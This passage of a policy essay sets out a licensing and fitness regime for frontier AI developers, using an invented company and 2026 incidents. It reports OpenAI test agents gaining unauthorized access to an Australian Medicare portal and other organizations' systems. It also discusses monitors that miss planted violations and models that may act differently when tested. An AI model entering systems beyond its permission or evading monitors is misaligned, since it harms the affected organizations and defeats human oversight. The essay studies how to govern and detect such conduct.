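Supporters can reply that most of Frazier's reasons for delegation concern expertise, which a private body could supply without holding the power that raises the constitutional problem. The private body could hire the engineers and design and run the tests, and an agency could make the decisions that bind companies. *Consumers' Research* allows an agency to take private advice as long as it keeps the power to decide.

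This reply is less convincing on speed. If an agency had to approve every new test and every order, a body that could update its tests in a week might wait months for permission to use them. The agency would also need enough experts of its own to recognize bad advice.

### Refusing, suspending and revoking an AI license

Congress could design a licensing system to satisfy the Fifth Circuit, which has taken a stricter view of enforcement than the Sixth. If the Supreme Court later adopted the Sixth Circuit's view, the system should still be lawful. A system designed for the more lenient view might have to stop enforcing its rules if the Court went the other way. The cautious version would divide the work like this:

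| Decision | What the private body does | What the agency does | When the decision takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Investigates the applicant and recommends refusal | Considers the application afresh and gives written reasons | When the agency issues its decision |
| Suspension | Reports the danger and requests an order | Issues a temporary order, then holds a prompt hearing | When the agency issues the order |
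| Revocation | Presents evidence and recommends revocation | Holds a hearing and decides both the facts and the penalty | After the agency's full review |

None of the court decisions requires these exact steps. *Alpine* is the closest precedent, but it concerned the expulsion of an existing member. Refusing a license would have much the same effect on a company already developing models when licensing began. Congress could give such companies provisional licenses, so that Northgate would not have to stop work while the agency considered its application.

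Suspension is the hardest of the three because it may be urgent. Suppose the private body's engineers discover at 8 a.m. that criminals are using Northgate's model to attack hospitals. Under the stricter view, the body shouldn't suspend Northgate's license itself, subject to later agency review, but it could send its evidence to an on-call agency official with authority to act. If the official signed a suspension order at 11 a.m., the delay would be three hours. The order could expire after ten days unless the agency confirmed it at a hearing.

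Revocation can usually wait for a government decision, because a suspension can deal with any immediate danger. *Alpine* would apparently let a private body's expulsion take effect without such a decision if the company missed its deadline to appeal. The Fifth Circuit's concern about settlements suggests that the agency should make the final decision even then. Otherwise, a small developer might give up its license because it could not afford a long case, without anyone in government having checked whether the accusation was true.

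Agency control over the final decision might not be enough, since the Fifth Circuit also objected to private searches and demands for records. The statute should therefore let the agency start, stop or take over any investigation, and require the private body to get the agency's approval before compelling a company to hand over evidence. For routine tests, the agency could make access to the company's models a condition of the license.

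All this would be expensive in horse racing, where the Authority's website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings by June 2026. An AI regulator overseeing six developers might consider only a few refusals, suspensions and revocations in a decade, so an agency could decide every case itself.

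## A continuing fitness regime applied to a frontier AI developer

An agency that decided every license case itself would still need to know when a developer was no longer fit. No US law specifies this for AI developers. Suppose Congress passed one that did, and that it covered Northgate, the invented chatbot company, which has reorganized itself into a group of companies.

The parent company, Northgate Group, raises money and appoints the leaders of its two subsidiaries. Northgate Research trains the models, and Northgate Services sells access to them. A self-regulatory body tests the models, examines the companies and makes recommendations, while a federal agency makes all binding decisions. Like the companies, the deadlines and thresholds are invented, and a legislature could reasonably choose others.

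### Which company holds the license

Northgate Research is the obvious candidate because it does the training. California's SB 53 regulates companies that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Like New York's law, SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, as Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) explains, but only to determine how many duties the developer has. It doesn't make a parent company answer for the instructions it gives.

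Suppose Group's board cuts Research's security budget from $200 million to $120 million despite a written objection from Research's head, and thieves then steal a model. If Research alone held the license, the agency would have to punish the company that had objected. Group could also move the engineers to a new subsidiary and abandon the penalized license.

In this regime, the three companies therefore hold one license jointly. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who did not propose a license, likewise allowed for regulating closely related companies as a group. In one of their examples, a developer owns a highly capable autonomous model that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. Each might be fairly safe alone, but the two could be dangerous together. If Research ran one model and Services ran the other, an agency that licensed the companies separately might approve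 both.

The drawback of a joint license is that it gives the agency some power over a parent that may have many other businesses. That power is limited because Group's conduct counts only if it affects the AI work, as the budget cut did, or shows dishonesty toward a regulator. If Group also owned warehouses, a fine for a blocked fire exit would not count, but lying to the fire inspector would, because the same directors vouch for Northgate's safety reports.

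The license contains separate permissions to train frontier models, to use them internally and to offer them to customers. The agency can restrict one without affecting the others.

### Internal use

A license limited to public releases would not have covered a June 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model researching spending on medicines gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model was experimental, that OpenAI did not intend to release it, and that it lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products.

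A developer can also build a business on using its models internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagined a developer using a powerful model to make money on the financial markets. The danger in that case would depend partly on the developer's staff and its other systems. Wills pointed out that supervisors with access to a company could learn about new capabilities before the public did.

Northgate's engineers may use its models thousands of times a day, too often to ask permission each time, so the agency approves internal uses by category. Northgate can use a model to summarize documents without filing anything, but it needs approval before it lets a new model reach outside networks, work for long periods without a person checking it, or help train its successor. It must keep logs of all three, which examiners can read.

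### Evidence of fitness

The regime judges Northgate by five criteria. Examiners can collect useful evidence on each, but none of them is fully measurable yet.

| Criterion | Evidence available now | What nobody can yet measure well |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Whether hired testers can steal a decoy file; how many people can copy a model's weights; how quickly departing employees lose access | Whether the defenses would stop a foreign intelligence service |
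| Control over its own systems | How many planted violations the monitors catch; how long staff take to stop an agent | Whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test |
| Adherence to its published safety framework | Dated test records, compared with each promise | Whether keeping every promise would make a model safe |
| Accurate reporting | A random sample of raw logs, compared with the company's reports; the dates on which employees first raised a problem | How many incidents left no trace in the logs |
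| Named responsible executives | Signed duties, board minutes and past decisions to stop or delay work | Whether an executive would defy the chief executive in a crisis |

To test control, examiners might plant 200 violations in Northgate's internal tests, such as an agent trying to open a forbidden website. If the monitors caught 190, the detection rate would be 95 percent. Even at that rate, they could miss several serious violations, because developers run so many tests. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* says that OpenAI's search for past incidents spanned "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If one run in 10 million contained a serious violation, a billion runs would contain 100, and Northgate's monitors would miss five. They could miss more, because examiners can plant only the kinds of violation they have thought of.

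Checking the accuracy of reports is expensive. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents, using around 7,000 specialized chips. A year at that rate would cost over $180 million, nearly all of the $200 million that Thomas's levy on computing power might raise for a self-regulatory body. The body could not afford to repeat every developer's search, but it could search a random sample of runs and check whether the developer had found the same problems.

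For the last criterion, Ball and Ramakrishnan mentioned that a law might require a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board. Northgate's officer signs the safety reports and can stop a training run. Examiners would want to know whether she ever has. If she approved all 40 requests she received in two years, they would have to interview her staff to find out whether the requests were sound or she was afraid to refuse one. Group's chief executive signs the reports too, so he can't easily blame her for a decision he forced on her.

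Northgate must meet a minimum standard on each criterion, because with a single total score, immaculate paperwork could make up for poor security. The agency does not refuse a license for lack of proof that no company could provide, but it can require extra caution. It might, for example, keep Northgate's most capable agents off the open internet until monitoring improves.

### One year at Northgate

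The self-regulatory body reviews all five criteria every January. Between reviews, Northgate must file when something important changes. Suppose it has an eventful 2028:

| Event | Filing and deadline | Reviewer | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's new chief executive is due to start on March 1 | Application by January 31, 30 days before | The body checks her record and the agency decides | Approval, approval with conditions, or refusal |
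| Group plans to sell a 25 percent stake to an investment fund on June 29 | Application by March 31, 90 days before | The agency, advised by national security officials | Approval, limits on the fund's access to technical information, or refusal |
| A weaker safety framework is due to take effect on August 2 | Notice by July 3, 30 days before, with both texts and the reasons for the change | The body's engineers advise and the agency decides | No objection, a license condition that keeps the old protection, or a full fitness review |
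| Research plans to start a training run ten times as large as any before on October 2 | Training plan by August 3, 60 days before | The body's engineers advise and the agency decides | Permission to start, permission with pauses for testing, or postponement |
| At 3 p.m. on November 14, staff learn that a test agent has entered another organization's computers | First notice by 3 p.m. on November 17; full report by December 14 | The agency's duty officer, then the body's investigators | Required repairs, a halt to similar tests, or suspension of a permission |

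Group's new chief executive needs approval even though she will not run Research, because she could overrule Research's safety staff. Suppose she left her last company during a dispute over hidden test results, and no regulator ever investigated. Checking her record against a list of disqualifying events would not reveal this, but calling her former colleagues might. The agency could approve her on condition that only the full board may dismiss the chief risk officer. If the chief executive's job fell vacant unexpectedly, another executive already approved by the agency could fill it temporarily.

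Northgate cannot complete the sale of the stake until the agency decides. FINRA lets a brokerage change owners first and unwind the deal if FINRA later objects, but an investor who has studied the design of an unreleased model can't give back what it has learned. Northgate also needs approval for any smaller stake that comes with a board seat or access to unreleased models, because the fund could otherwise try to avoid review by buying 24 percent.

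Research must submit a training plan for any run more than three times as large as the biggest one the agency has reviewed. If the rule compared each run with the previous one, Research could multiply the size by 2.9 twice, making a run more than eight times as large as the original, without submitting a plan. Because compute is an imperfect guide to danger, Research must also submit a plan before a smaller run if it expects a major gain in dangerous capabilities.

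The agency can extend its 60-day deadline only once, by 30 days and with written reasons. If it still hasn't decided, Research may begin, so the agency cannot stop a training run by failing to answer. The sale of the stake does not go ahead by default, because the agency could not undo the harm if the fund turned out to be working for a hostile government.

Northgate weakened its safety promises and planned its largest training run shortly after a new chief executive and a new investor took over. The training plan is due the day after the weaker framework takes effect. Each of these changes might look acceptable on its own, so one official at the agency should handle all of Northgate's filings and have the power to combine them into a single fitness review.

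### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

A real company, Anthropic, made a change like Northgate's in 2026. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risk, took effect on February 24. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports.

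Under the illustrative regime, Anthropic would have had to give notice by January 25, with both versions and its reasons. Existing law gives an agency less basis to act, since SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its published framework but lets the developer replace it with a weaker one. The regime's rule would cover every public safety commitment, whatever document contained it, because a company could otherwise keep its strongest promises in a voluntary policy and drop them without telling the agency.

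Anthropic has a reasonable defense. If a careful developer pauses while a careless one continues, the careless one may take the lead, and the public may be no safer. Punishing a company for withdrawing a promise would also discourage others from making promises. A rival that had never pledged to pause would keep its license without being questioned.

But the pledge was useful only if Anthropic would keep it when pausing put the company at a disadvantage, and the most predictable disadvantage is losing ground to competitors. The new commitment is also harder to check, because examiners would have to judge how far ahead Anthropic was as well as whether its safeguards were adequate, and much of the evidence about its lead would be in its rivals' confidential files.

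The change alone should not make a developer unfit. Anthropic announced it openly, which counts in its favor when judging whether it reports accurately. The agency would still need to ask what would now stop a dangerous training run, since reporting a danger does not prevent it. The best answer to the competition problem is to put the same duty to pause in every frontier developer's license, so that no US company would lose ground to another by honoring it.

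This solution has two problems. A US license would not bind a developer training models in China. The agency would also have to define "adequate safeguards", and its early definitions would be crude. For example, it might forbid a larger training run until a company's monitors caught 95 percent of planted violations, even though nobody knows whether 95 percent is enough.

### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

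The June incident in Australia is a test case for the regime's reporting rules. OpenAI's model entered the Medicare statistics portal on June 18, US time (June 19 in Australia). Information Age reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12. On September 10, Australian time, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had read anyone's medical records.

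So the incident went unrecorded for up to 54 days, and OpenAI then took at least another 29 to report it. Whether the report was late depends on when the clock starts. With a 72-hour deadline, the main choices give these results:

| When the clock starts | Starting date | Deadline | Days late on September 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the event | June 19 | June 22 | 80 |
| When OpenAI should have known, if its monitors should have raised an alarm immediately | June 19 | June 22 | 80 |
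| When OpenAI should have known, if a search of past runs should have found the incident within two weeks of July 21 | August 4 | August 7 | 34 |
| At discovery | August 12 | August 15 | 26 |

A deadline that runs from the event is easy to apply because nobody has to argue about what the company knew. But it would put OpenAI in breach before anyone there had noticed a problem. It would also discourage companies from searching old records, since every incident they found would mean they had missed a deadline. OpenAI found the portal incident because it went looking after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a break-in it disclosed on July 21. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, agreed at an Australian parliamentary hearing that without the company's email the portal incident might never have come to light.

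Starting the reporting clock at discovery removes that disincentive, but it favors companies with poor monitoring. A company can also delay admitting that it has discovered anything. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts". New York's law limits this excuse because the clock can also start when a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred.

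The date when a company should have known is in principle the fairest starting point, but it is the hardest to establish. IT-Online reports that OpenAI said its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff for an urgent review. This shows that such monitoring is possible, but not that every careful developer had it in June. An agency can avoid judging with hindsight by writing a minimum monitoring standard into each license. The company should then know about an incident when the required monitoring would have raised an alarm.

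Northgate's regime combines these ideas. The 72-hour reporting period starts when the company reasonably believes an incident occurred, or when it would have if it had done the required monitoring. If Northgate finds an older incident through its own search and reports it within 72 hours, the agency reduces any penalty for missing it earlier. Every report must state when the incident happened, and a long gap between the incident and its detection counts as evidence of weak control.

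If the monitoring standard had not existed in June, OpenAI's report would have been at least 26 days late. The agency would treat those 26 days as a reporting failure and the earlier 54 days as a question about control. It would give some credit for the search that uncovered the incident.

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He said the company had learned that telling people was better, even with partial information. A first notice to Northgate's agency therefore needs to include only the affected system, the approximate time, what the company knows so far and the name of someone to call. The full report comes 30 days later.

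OpenAI's own rules might still leave the worst cases without a deadline. On September 16, it published a voluntary framework for disclosing unexpected behavior by its models. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. It set no timetable for complex cases. OpenAI said the Hugging Face break-in would have counted as complex, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). These targets are for informing the public, and an organization with an unfixed security flaw in its website needs to be told sooner.

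After OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, Fortune (2026) reported that no US legislation required the company to disclose such incidents, though the EU's AI Act might. In October, the administration's Super Intelligence Force called reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* noted that the report of this statement did not specify any sanctions or any way to check whether companies complied. Jay Clayton, who leads the group, has said it is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026).

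### The nine days after the email

Delays within the Australian government followed OpenAI's report, and a faster report would not have prevented them. OpenAI emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and Services Australia's cybersecurity team found the email about 36 hours later. The agency took the portal offline on September 15. Information Age reports that the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident only on September 19.

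Northgate must therefore keep trying until someone at the affected organization confirms receiving the notice. The agency also needs a desk staffed day and night, and must pass urgent reports to other governments the same day. Without such a desk, a strict deadline might only move the delay from the company to the regulator.

A single late report about a portal that held no patient records would probably justify a fine. But by the time of Kwon's testimony, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations around the world about incidents involving its agents. Incidents at that many organizations raise doubts about OpenAI's control over its agents, even if each one was minor. OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that the agents had acted on their own. Clayton said in an interview that companies are responsible if their AI products hack websites.

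Under the regime, the agency could restrict OpenAI's permission for internal use, perhaps by keeping test agents off the live internet until OpenAI's monitors passed a test with planted violations. OpenAI has since made a similar change voluntarily. IT-Online reports that the company blocked live internet access in the research environments involved and now supplies stored copies of web pages instead. If the block were a license condition, OpenAI would need the agency's consent to restore access.

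### Why revocation may not be credible

Revoking Northgate's license would disrupt its customers, who might include hospitals, banks and the Defense Department. The engineers who knew how to secure the models might leave, but the models would still exist. Northgate's directors can foresee this, so they may doubt that the agency would ever revoke the license.

Suppose Northgate could save $500 million by skipping some security work, and revocation would cost it $20 billion. The threat would deter directors who cared only about money if they thought the chance of revocation was above 2.5 percent. But they might think the chance was lower, because hospitals depend on Northgate. A three-month halt to training that cost Northgate $1.2 billion would deter them only if they thought the chance of a halt was above about 42 percent. They might well expect a halt, though, because an agency could impose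 one without closing anything that customers use.

The government has another conflict of interest because it is also a customer. If the Defense Department relied on Northgate, it might ask the agency to be lenient, and the president could dismiss an agency head who refused. Congress could require such requests to be made in writing and published, which would make the pressure more embarrassing but would not stop it.

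The agency therefore needs sanctions that it could use in an ordinary year.

**Limits on release.** The agency can block a new model, or allow Northgate to offer it only to certain customers or without certain features. Existing customers keep what they already have. These limits work well when the danger comes from what outsiders might do with the model. They would not have addressed the Medicare incident, because OpenAI never planned to release that model. Northgate could also keep using a blocked model internally to build a better one.

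**An outside monitor** is an expert, chosen by the agency and paid by Northgate, who works inside the company for two years with access to its logs, staff and meetings. A monitor suits a company that has reported late or lost track of its own agents. The agency can impose one early because it costs little and disrupts nobody. But few people have the skills for the job, and after two years with the same people, a monitor may come to see problems as they do. The monitor should report any serious danger to the agency the same day, without showing Northgate's lawyers a draft.

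**A halt to new training.** Northgate may continue to serve its customers but may not start training a new frontier model. This mainly hurts the company's future business, which its directors care about, and does little harm to the hospitals. OpenAI showed that a halt is possible when it paused training and evaluation involving tool use for its most capable models after its incidents in 2026. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, whereas Northgate would have to convince the agency before resuming.

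A halt is also the hardest of these sanctions to define and enforce. Northgate must still be able to retrain a model to fix a dangerous flaw, and it might describe an ordinary improvement as a repair. Examiners would need records of how the company used its computers. Rivals would gain ground during the halt, so officials worried about China might press the agency to end it early. To make that pressure easier to resist, the order should list what Northgate must do before it can resume, such as catching 190 of 200 planted violations in two consecutive tests.

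Fines are easy to impose, but Northgate earns $6 billion a year and could treat a small one as a cost of doing business. Removing a named executive is also easy, but her replacement might have the same budget and the same orders from Group.

The agency can make the threat of revocation more credible by preparing for it before anything goes wrong. Large US banks must already plan for their own failure. Northgate could likewise be required to keep an up-to-date plan for transferring its customers, and government departments that depend on it could be required to arrange a second supplier. If the agency revoked the license, a temporary administrator would run the existing models for up to a year while the hospitals switched. Group would lose the right to train or sell models, and would have to sell Research and Services to an owner the agency considered fit.
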